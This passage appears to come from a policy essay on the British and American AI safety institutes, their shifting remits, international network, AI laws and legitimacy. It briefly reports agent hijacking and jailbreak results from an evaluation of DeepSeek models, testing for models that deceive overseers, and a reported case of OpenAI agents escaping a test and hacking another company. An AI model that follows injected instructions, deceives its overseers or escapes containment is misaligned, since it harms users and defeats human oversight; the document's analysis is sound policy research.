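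The order did not change what the government regulates or tests. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one and existing statutes, rules and contracts keep their wording. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was to propose a new definition to Congress, within 60 days according to Stanciuc. By 12 October Reuters was using the centre's new name.

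The choice of word still matters for loss of control, because researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that outthinks the best human minds in nearly every field. Jason Blazakis, in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), argues that Trump had entered a dispute over whether such machines would bring abundance or disaster. A more practical problem is that the order applies the word to every system the law already counts as AI, including ones that recommend films, so federal officials who want to warn about machines far cleverer than people now need another word for them.

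The centre's first steps under its new name suggest continuity. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more someone can do with a model than without it, and testers mostly apply the idea to misuse. The draft appeared about two weeks after ABC News reported that the centre no longer published its research, but it doesn't show that the pause on evaluation reports was over, because guidance on method is easier to release than a judgment on an American company's model.

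### DeepSeek and the nationality of a model

CAISI published its first large evaluation under Lutnick's instructions on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones, three by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese frontier models, including tests of whether they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

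The centre reported several kinds of result:

- On capability, the best American models did better on most tests, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks.
- On cost, one American model matched DeepSeek's best performance for 35% less on average.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
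- When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models.

Only the last result depends on where the models came from. An agent that hands over its user's passwords is dangerous whether its developer is in Hangzhou or San Francisco, and a company choosing software would want to know about it. A weaker, more expensive model is a bad purchase, but it does not threaten anyone's safety. The centre reported on capability and cost because Lutnick had asked it to follow international competition.

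National origin most affected what the centre chose to test and how it framed the results. The centre had a benchmark only for the Chinese government's narratives, so it could not have discovered whether an American model favoured Washington's. It also treated rising downloads of DeepSeek's models as part of the concern. Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but the tests covered one Chinese company and contain no evidence about other foreign models, such as French or Korean ones.

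The AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied some of the same developers, but as makers of open models. It reports on its website that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Comparing open models with closed ones draws attention to the difficulty of recalling an open model, which applies to American models too.

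CAISI also didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because its staff could download the models and run them. The view that institutes need developers' permission is about closed models and early access, and it has little force for open models after release. Developers can't refuse tests of published weights, but they also can't learn about flaws from those tests before release.

### Work that does not fit a story of narrowing

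AISI has kept working on risks other than weapons and hacking, and this work includes some of its best-known research. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published its study of political persuasion, led by Kobi Hackenburg. In three experiments, almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

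This is a serious study of a social harm, and AISI still features it prominently, but it is weaker evidence about the remit than it appears. Experiments this large take a long time, so the researchers had probably planned them before the name change. Political persuasion also fits a security remit, because a hostile government might use it.

AISI's survey of emotional use is harder to fit into its remit, because no attacker is involved when a lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot. The survey asked a representative sample of about 2,000 British people whether they had used AI for emotional purposes such as companionship or support. A third had done so in the past year, 8% did so every week, and 4% every day. AISI published these figures in the Trends Report, alongside its results on pathogens and hacking. The government's factsheet on the report says the tests cover areas "critical to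 national security and public safety", and this survey would have to come under public safety.

AISI's grants are mixed evidence about which risks it kept. In May 2024 the government announced an £8.5 million programme on "systemic" safety, meaning how AI affects the institutions and services that use it. The £200,000 grants for outside researchers came from this programme. It covered deepfakes and misinformation, but also cyberattacks and failures in sectors such as finance and energy, so only part of the money was for what critics call present harms. In July 2025 AISI and its partners launched the Alignment Project, on keeping models under human control, with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million. These two programmes are not the whole budget, but the difference between them is consistent with AISI keeping social effects in its remit and giving them less money.

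In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should mean preventing or reducing any harm that AI systems cause. They observe that people in the field tend to describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems, and consider this a mistake because it hides how much that work has in common with research on bias, misinformation and privacy. Their definition is close to the one the British government adopted in 2023, so the broad meaning was not a later invention by critics. But AISI already had a broad definition when it published its narrow results in 2024, which shows that adopting one does not ensure that staff are assigned to all the harms it covers.

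The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also widened its work from finished models to the way companies build them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, AISI warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A test shortly before release comes too late for these earlier risks. AISI proposed to work with developers on new technical controls, which might later inform formal standards. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised at the United Nations to work towards principles for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

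The statement gives AISI a larger role but no additional power, since it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed controls on training, internal use and containment among the gaps in British law. AISI and the committee had identified much the same problem, but AISI wanted companies to help solve it, while the committee thought this required legislation.

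### What happened to each risk

A risk may be called "dropped" when an institute loses responsibility for it, when the institute keeps responsibility but spends little on it, or when another public body deals with it instead. The exclusion view predicts mostly the first two outcomes, while the division-of-labour view depends on the third. Some risks were never in an institute's remit, so they can't have been dropped from it.

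| Risk | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Kept | Kept, but shared with the NSA and other agencies |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Kept | Kept |
| Loss of control | Kept | Missing from the 2025 instructions; companies promised to monitor it under the 2026 Accord |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse and similar crime | Added in 2025, with the Home Office | Missing from the 2025 instructions |
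| Manipulation | Kept | Kept mainly as foreign influence |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped, and partly handled by other bodies | Dropped, with weaker federal enforcement elsewhere |
| Work | Kept on a small scale; other parts of government lead | Handled by another department |
| Concentration of power | Never an area of testing; partly handled by the competition regulator | Outside the 2025 instructions; partly handled by competition agencies |
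| Environment | Outside the founding remit | Outside the 2025 instructions |
| Rivalry with foreign models | Outside the founding remit | Added in 2025 |

Bias is the risk most clearly dropped in both countries, but the consequences differ. In Britain, the laws that ministers named in 2025 still apply. A rejected job applicant can claim indirect discrimination, which covers a rule that disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it. This partly supports the division-of-labour view. But the applicant has to suspect that software treated her unfairly, and her claim is against the employer. Under this arrangement, nobody is responsible for examining a general-purpose model for bias before thousands of employers start using it, which AISI could have done.

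The American government also weakened the alternative. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against "disparate impact", the American counterpart of indirect discrimination and the kind of bias found in the care-allocation program. States and private litigants can still act, but within a few months the federal government had removed bias from its institute's work and reduced its own enforcement. The exclusion view is right about the outcome here. Its proponents usually blame an institute preoccupied with catastrophe, but that had little to do with this outcome, because the White House made both decisions.

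On the exclusion view, speculative dangers should crowd out present ones, so the omission of loss of control from the American remit is surprising. Lutnick left out both the most speculative danger and the most ordinary, neither of which involves an adversary. His centre was to look for covert behaviour in the systems of rival countries, whereas Britain's AISI tests whether any model might deceive the people in charge of it.

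The evidence suggests that AI's effects on work were left mainly to other parts of government. AISI's productivity pilot and its labour-market research with Google DeepMind are small relative to the problem, but a testing institute has no obvious advantage in studying unemployment. The British government has a unit for the future of work, and the AI Action Plan assigned the subject to the US Department of Labor, though this does not show that either handles it well.

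The environment was never part of AISI's remit, since its founders had mentioned energy only as something AI might make cleaner and more plentiful. In the United States, the Action Plan recommended removing climate change, but from NIST's general framework rather than the institute's remit. A data centre's electricity and water use is also easy to measure without access to a model, so the case for making either institute responsible for measuring it is weak.

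Concentration of power is the hardest risk to place. Competition regulators in both countries can act against a company that abuses its position in a market. Donelan's foreword described the broader risk of unaccountable power in the hands of a few people, which could arise without any breach of competition law. A company might sell its models at a fair price, face several rivals, and still decide with a handful of others how millions of people get their information. No benchmark measures that, and a tester that depends on those companies for access is poorly positioned to investigate it.

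## How far the definition spread to other countries and into law

The British and American governments could set the remits of only their own institutes. For the institutes' account of AI risk to count elsewhere, other governments had to adopt it, or at least let the institutes speak for it, which is roughly what Callon meant by mobilisation. The account could spread through an international network of institutes or through laws that require companies to assess particular dangers. The network has mostly spread testing methods, while the laws repeat much more of the original list of dangers. Of the laws in Europe and three American states, only the European one gives a safety institute a role in enforcement.

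### The network agreed at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes, though several did not have one yet. CFG, a European think tank, notes in its brief *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that each government was free to decide what its institute should do. The European Commission gave the job to its AI Office, which was originally meant to enforce the EU's AI Act. CFG thought this made the office an outlier that might struggle to do an institute's work. Since joining required so little of a government, membership alone is weak evidence that it accepted the British view of the danger.

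Officials launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was included although it had no institute. Germany and Italy, which had joined the Seoul agreement, were not on the list, and neither was China.

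The network's *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. It refers to the risks of advanced AI without listing any. The first joint research agenda covered synthetic content, such as sexual images made without the subject's consent, child sexual abuse material, and voices or faces that fraudsters use to impersonate people. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), governments and philanthropies promised more than $11 million for this research. South Korea alone pledged $1.8 million a year for four years. These harms were already happening, so the network's first funded project does not fit the complaint that the institutes cared only about future catastrophes.

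The members have published three joint tests:

- In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff led a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it should have kept to a given text.
- In February 2025, members ran an exercise on cybersecurity and on safeguards in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine languages in depth, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu.
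- In July 2025, they tested agents. As *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains, Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

All three exercises were mainly about method. According to the report on the agent tests, the results were not the main focus. In the pilot, members learned that small differences in how two institutes set up the same test could change the score, which matters when comparing results across countries. Llama was an open model, so they could test it without asking Meta. The network has never had its own agreement giving members access to unreleased models, so a Kenyan or Australian official who wanted to know about one had to rely on the company or on what AISI and the American centre chose to share.

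### Who sets the agenda

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. No public document records who proposed the change, but the American centre hosted the meeting, and Lutnick had removed "safety" from that centre's name six months earlier.

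NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American centre with founding the network. NIST says the aims of taking part are to promote innovation, reflect "American values" and counter authoritarian influence, and that the centre will continue to advocate for American interests there.

The United States had by then stopped taking part in the joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which codes every member's role in the three exercises, finds that the Americans were absent from the third. The report on the multilingual half of the second exercise doesn't list them either, so they may have joined only the cybersecurity half. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that the American withdrawal has left the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal".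 That is a fair description of testing, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published exercise after July 2025, but it fits guidance less well, because American influence there has if anything grown.

The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on a NIST draft and points readers to two collections of ready-made tests, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. The United States, Britain and Singapore, which had led the first joint test, therefore also supplied most of the material that the guidance visibly draws on. Other members contributed shorter pieces, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a French one on what to test first when money is short.

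The guidance is sensible and narrow. It covers tests that somebody else has built and a computer can mark, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes safeguard testing, agent testing, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, which are the tests AISI is best known for. It also excludes the interpretation of results, the stage at which members would have had to agree on how much danger a score represents. In 2024 they had planned to share approaches to interpreting tests.

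They had already come close to this disagreement in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of good practice on which members agreed, such as stating an objective, publishing methods and considering different languages and cultures. Members left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm. An institute can follow all eight points whether it tests for pathogens, racial bias or bad customer service.

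The members did recognise one way method can shape a definition of risk. In their guidance, they warn that automating marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, and they tell evaluators to check the automated marks against human judgement.

### What other governments added

Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre that opened in 2022, before AISI existed, so Singapore did not simply copy Britain. It joined in testing general-purpose models but also pressed for evaluators to test whole applications, which AISI had mostly not done. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for this approach because people meet AI through applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised AISI on much the same grounds two years earlier. Singapore also has a commercial reason to test applications, because its officials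 want local businesses to adopt AI and trust it.

Japan stayed closer to the British definition. CFG groups it with Britain, the United States and the EU as having committed to test advanced models and expressed concern about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and loss of control. But the Japanese institute's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety also includes fairness, privacy and explainability, which suggests that an institute can address both severe and ordinary dangers.

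Canada's AI safety institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust their results. The paper, published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute, makes exceptions for material that might help someone attack a computer network or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Canada thus agrees with AISI about which knowledge is too dangerous to publish, but asks evaluators to disclose more about everything else than AISI usually does.

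India announced its institute in January 2025 and is not a member of the network. Universities and companies carry out the institute's projects, which emphasize Indian data and the country's many languages and social groups. Like Britain, India chose to have its institute identify risks and help set standards rather than regulate. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has described safety as closely tied to inclusion and called for fair access to data and computing power. On that view, being unable to build or study AI is part of the problem, and the kind of model testing done in London cannot detect it.

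China has counterparts but no single equivalent. In 2024 Ziosi and colleagues named the Chinese AI Safety Network as a body that might play a similar role. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It resembles the British model mainly in that it represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. The word "development" in its name reflects a long-standing Chinese position that safety should not be a reason to deny other countries advanced technology.

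The most detailed alternative comes from Africa, where Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) proposed a continent-wide institute in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. They cite a survey in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Their institute would test models developed in Africa, research risks in the region, and seek enough computing power to also test frontier models. They also want an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, because a model that recognises incitement in English may miss it in Oromo.

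Much of this is familiar from Britain, including the institute itself and the ambition to test frontier models, but the list of dangers is different. Segun and colleagues include surveillance by African governments, citing activists in Uganda who worry about facial-recognition cameras that the police say have helped them track down more than 836 suspects. They also discuss dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies, pressure on scarce water, and electronic waste, which harms people who recycle it for a living. They would base the whole approach on human rights. The British remit mostly covers threats from criminals, hostile states and the models themselves, whereas in Segun and colleagues' account the government that runs or funds an institute may also be the source of the harm.

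### A wider list from the same experts

Segun and colleagues grouped their risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, three headings from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they called the gold standard in the field. World leaders had commissioned this series of reports at the Bletchley summit to review the science. The African researchers therefore adopted a framework that came out of the British summit, and included in it harms that AISI does not study.

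Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the framework's three headings in the second edition but limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They note in a footnote that this leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio presents the narrower scope as the result of extensive consultation and a way to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. This applies the division-of-labour view to international reviews. The change also shows the drawback of borrowing somebody else's definition, because the African proposal's chapter on environmental harm no longer has a counterpart in the edition that governments now read.

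Even so, the 2026 list is wider than either institute's remit:

| Type of risk | Risks covered in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; loss of human autonomy |

Unreliable systems, jobs and pathogens each have their own section. A narrower British or American remit therefore can't be explained by experts in this field recognising only weapons, hacking and loss of control as risks.

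These are largely the same experts who advise the institutes. Bengio sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. AISI staff and Bengio's own institute in Montreal provide the report's secretariat, and its writers include people from Apollo Research and Epoch AI. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also the Ada Lovelace Institute. The senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting claims of imminent catastrophe, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House office that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers. The writers had full discretion over the content, though a secretariat can still influence a document by organising it.

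### "Safety" in European, American and Chinese texts

Governments may also use the same word for different things. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They treated phrases such as "conformity assessment" as single terms and counted how often two terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 terms.

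Common words will often appear together by accident, so Guo and Zhang used a measure that corrects for this, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ [−log₂ P(x, y)]

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 when the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 when neither appears without the other.

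| Texts | Term closest to "safety" | Second closest |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health (0.517) | Security (0.319) |
| United States | Robustness (0.383) | Reliability (0.342) |
| China | Stability (0.242) | Evaluation (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang studied the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. They conclude that European officials treat AI as a product that must not injure anyone, American officials treat it as engineering that must work under stress, and Chinese officials treat it as part of the social order. They call this "structural incommensurability". In their view, the three governments have defined three different things rather than disagreed about how to regulate the same one, and technical adjustments alone cannot bring them into line.

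The European result is the best supported, since "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". A single occurrence of a word falls inside about 15 windows as the window moves through the text, so the strongest American association probably rests on one passage. The same is true of "reliability". Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the American corpus partly reflects the views of the previous administration.

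Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts can differ from what officials do. They studied laws, orders and strategies, not the institutes, whose staff have run the same tests on the same models across several of these borders. This joint testing counts against the strongest version of their claim. But the institutes managed it partly by letting each member interpret the results, and the kind of differences Guo and Zhang describe would matter most in that interpretation.

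Guo and Zhang also use the phrase "passage point", though they don't cite Callon. To find the terms through which power is exercised, they calculated each term's eigenvector centrality, which is high when a term is linked to other highly connected terms. The top three in the European texts were "conformity assessment" (0.455), "notified body" (0.451) and "quality management" (0.451). A conformity assessment checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale, and a notified body is an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do these checks. Guo and Zhang call this a "bureaucratic passage point" because a company must pass through it to reach the European market.

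The European passage point that Guo and Zhang identified is a required assessment, not a safety institute. It comes closer to Callon's "obligatory" than anything AISI had in its voluntary agreements. But a word's position in a network of words cannot show whether companies accept the problem or keep to their roles. The AI Act also lets the makers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. The requirement applies to products such as hiring and credit software, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models under separate rules.

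### The definition in law

A legal definition is harder to change than an institute's remit. Kyle could drop bias from AISI's work with a letter and a press release, but a legislature has to amend a statute. Companies also hire people and build their compliance around a law's terms, and they have little reason to report on a harm that those terms leave out.

The AI Act defines systemic risk broadly. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that arise from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 makes this more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

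1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Loss of control.
3. Help with cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation.

They must always consider the four risks, and must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. All four were central to AISI's founding document in 2023. So was bias, which is not one of the four.

As with the companies' own thresholds, this can't simply be credited to AISI. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, academics and campaign groups, and Bengio chaired one of the drafting groups. The common source that best explains the British definition probably also explains much of the European one.

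The European AI Office has powers that no other member of the network has. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in July 2025, but it must still comply with the Act if it offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The AI Office comes close to being an obligatory passage point for those companies because of the Act, not because it belongs to the network. The law also influences the institutes. The network's 2026 guidance cites the code's requirement that evaluations be reproducible and that their results hold outside the test.

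American states have used narrower terms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's approach closely. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026.

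The words "single incident" narrow the definition considerably. If a model gives slightly worse advice to millions of people, or leads thousands of employers to reject good applicants, the total damage could exceed $1 billion without meeting the definition. Other laws may cover those harms, but SB 53 does not require developers to look for them. Like a cyber range, the definition favours dangers with a clear beginning and end.

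| Law | Main risk term | Public body or outside examiner | Role for a safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Systemic risk | AI Office | Yes, as the regulator |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | No required test |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No required test |
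| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Independent auditors, from 2028 | No required test |

None of the three states requires a company to go to the American centre before releasing a model. A developer could use the centre's results as evidence that it had assessed a risk properly, but it could also use its own tests or a private evaluator's. The Illinois law comes nearest to what Hogarth asked for in 2023, an examiner from outside the company, although it leaves companies to hire the examiner themselves. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

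## Do the institutes have a legitimate claim to define AI risk?

Legislators voted on the definitions of risk in the European and American laws, but nobody voted on AISI's definition. Ministers set up the institute, officials drew up its list of dangers, and a later minister shortened that list in a letter. Governments often create expert bodies this way, and many of those bodies deserve the trust people put in them. But AISI and CAISI need a basis other than a vote for their influence over what counts as a risk.

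The more authority the institutes claim, the stronger their justification must be. An institute that only reports that a model took over a simulated network needs little justification beyond competence. But if its tests determine which dangers companies and ministers take seriously, people who suffer other harms can fairly ask who gave it that authority.

### Three sources of legitimacy

Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote about the European Union, distinguished two reasons people might accept an authority. Input legitimacy comes from the say that the governed have in decisions, through elections or other participation. Output legitimacy comes from solving problems that people want solved. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process in between. It depends on whether decision-makers explain themselves, open their records and listen to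 people with a stake in the outcome. Schmidt thought that good results could partly make up for a lack of participation, and that participation could partly make up for poor results. Good procedure can't make up for bad results in the same way, but secrecy or favouritism can discredit good results.

Both institutes have some input legitimacy because elected politicians control them. In Britain this is weaker than it looks. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), quotes Labour's 2024 manifesto commitment to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but voters got a voluntary tester with a narrower remit. Donald Trump campaigned that year on repealing his predecessor's AI order, so Lutnick's changes to the American centre arguably have a stronger electoral mandate than Kyle's changes to AISI. Neither institute gives people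 harmed by AI a formal say in what it tests, and many of those people live in other countries and cannot vote in either election.

AISI does fairly well on procedure. Anyone can run its Inspect software, and it published a detailed account of its own security failure in July 2026. But Kyle announced the change of remit as a finished decision, and AISI keeps many results private. CAISI has done worse since the summer, when it stopped publishing model evaluations.

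AISI's best claim to legitimacy is its results. Its testers found flaws that companies then fixed, including some that could have helped people make weapons. The size of the benefit is unknown because nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. The more basic difficulty is that whether results are good depends on which problems AISI is supposed to solve. Someone worried about a pandemic may think its work is very useful, but it has done nothing for a job applicant rejected by a biased program. Legitimacy based on results, or output legitimacy, therefore can't fully replace giving people a say in which problems AISI works on.

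### Rost's assessment of AISI

The most systematic attempt to judge AISI by such standards is *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, written in April 2026 by Tony Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon. Rost used six questions from political theory to assess six ways of governing AI, and rated each way on each question. "Strong" means that working institutions meet the requirement, and "adequate" that they mostly meet it, with minor gaps. "Strained" means that they partly meet it and need reform to do better. "Failing" means that they don't meet the core of it and have no means of doing so.

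| Dimension | Question | Rating for AISI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does the arrangement justify its decisions in terms that those subject to them could reasonably accept? | Strained | Ministers created AISI without legislation, changed its mandate twice in 15 months and left out bias and wider social harms |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Adequate | AISI publishes reports and tools and faces parliamentary scrutiny, but nobody has to disclose a refusal of access |
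| Corrigibility | Does anyone outside have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system? | Failing | AISI can't compel disclosure, require changes or block a release |
| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Strained | Companies can withdraw cooperation at will, and the change of name reduced civil society's access |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the level where it works, with room for self-determination? | Adequate | AISI shares tools and works with other countries' institutes, though the network is fragile |
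| Institutional resilience | Does the arrangement have backups, and does it cope with stress? | Strained | AISI has no basis in law and no replacement, though its public software would survive it |

For comparison, Rost rated the American regulation of medical devices that use AI as strong on accountability and corrigibility, because the regulator can recall a product. The companies' voluntary safety commitments did worst, failing four of the six criteria.

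Two of Rost's ratings of AISI can be disputed on his own definitions. He rated AISI as failing on corrigibility but the voluntary commitments as only strained, because companies can correct their own models. But his question concerns outside authority, and AISI tests the same companies. Rost concedes that another reviewer might mark the commitments as failing too. His "adequate" rating for AISI's accountability seems to combine two relationships. The rating is reasonable for AISI's accountability to ministers and Parliament, who can question its conduct and change its funding. But AISI can't impose consequences on companies, so it would rate much worse as a forum for holding them to account.

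Rost acknowledges the larger limits. He was the only rater, and he devised the questions himself for the extreme case of superintelligent AI. Six cases are also too few to show causes, so he can't tell whether AISI struggles because the models are so capable or because its powers are so weak. He offers his patterns as hypotheses for others to test.

He also wrote before most of the events of 2026, which would change some of the ratings:

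- Corrigibility would remain failing for AISI. The American government now has a better case, because Lutnick's June order did take two models offline, but neither institute issued it.
- Subsidiarity looks closer to strained. In September a request from Washington decided whether a British public body could do its job.
- Resilience could stay at strained. AISI lost access to new models for weeks, but it also survived the break-up of its parent department and its own July incident, and it was testing again by October.
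- Accountability has somewhat more support than before, since AISI disclosed that incident and arranged for METR to review it.
- Non-domination would stay at strained for an additional reason. Rost wrote that power ran entirely in the companies' favour, but a foreign government turned out to have some of it.

Legitimacy would not change, because ministers still had not given AISI a basis in law.

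### A body without a statute

No act of Parliament created AISI, so no act sets its duties or prevents a minister from closing it. Labour repeated its promise of binding rules in the King's Speech of 2024 but had not introduced a bill to fulfil that promise by mid-October 2026, according to Rough. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not used that power by then. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

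In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". He also told companies that can't adequately control a system's risks, "do not release" it. He could only appeal to them, because no British law let AISI stop a launch.

A week later the government tabled the clause on inspecting AI companies as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government plans to follow it with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Smith adds that ministers could impose sanctions on companies that don't comply, and that the clause could apply to a developer whose model an energy company uses. Smith's main complaint is that the government added the clause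 at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving probably one day for serious scrutiny.

This complaint is justified even for people who want the powers. A vote in Parliament would give the powers better democratic backing than AISI has ever had, but MPs would have had little time to debate what the government may look for. Much of the detail would come in secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually only accept or reject as a whole. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still said Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

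Parliament has paid considerable attention to AISI, though no statute requires it to. In a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. She requested an answer within two weeks. On 13 October former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee why they had left over safety concerns. The committee put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then heard from AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

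Most of this scrutiny concerned whether the companies were safe and whether the state had enough power over them, and less of it concerned whether AISI tests for the right harms. The main exception is the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), whose list of key risks starts with discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee's members wanted a new oversight body for the whole AI supply chain. People already hold the rights on such a list and can go to court over them, which gives it one clear advantage over a tester's list.

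AISI also has no legal duty to publish what it finds about a company's model, and no statutory right to do so if the company objects. The public knows about its reports to OpenAI on biological safeguards mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them. Secrecy makes sense while attackers can still exploit a flaw, but much less sense once the company has fixed it. Security researchers often agree to keep a software flaw private for a set period and then publish it. AISI could adopt a similar rule for all but its classified work.

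### The charge of capture

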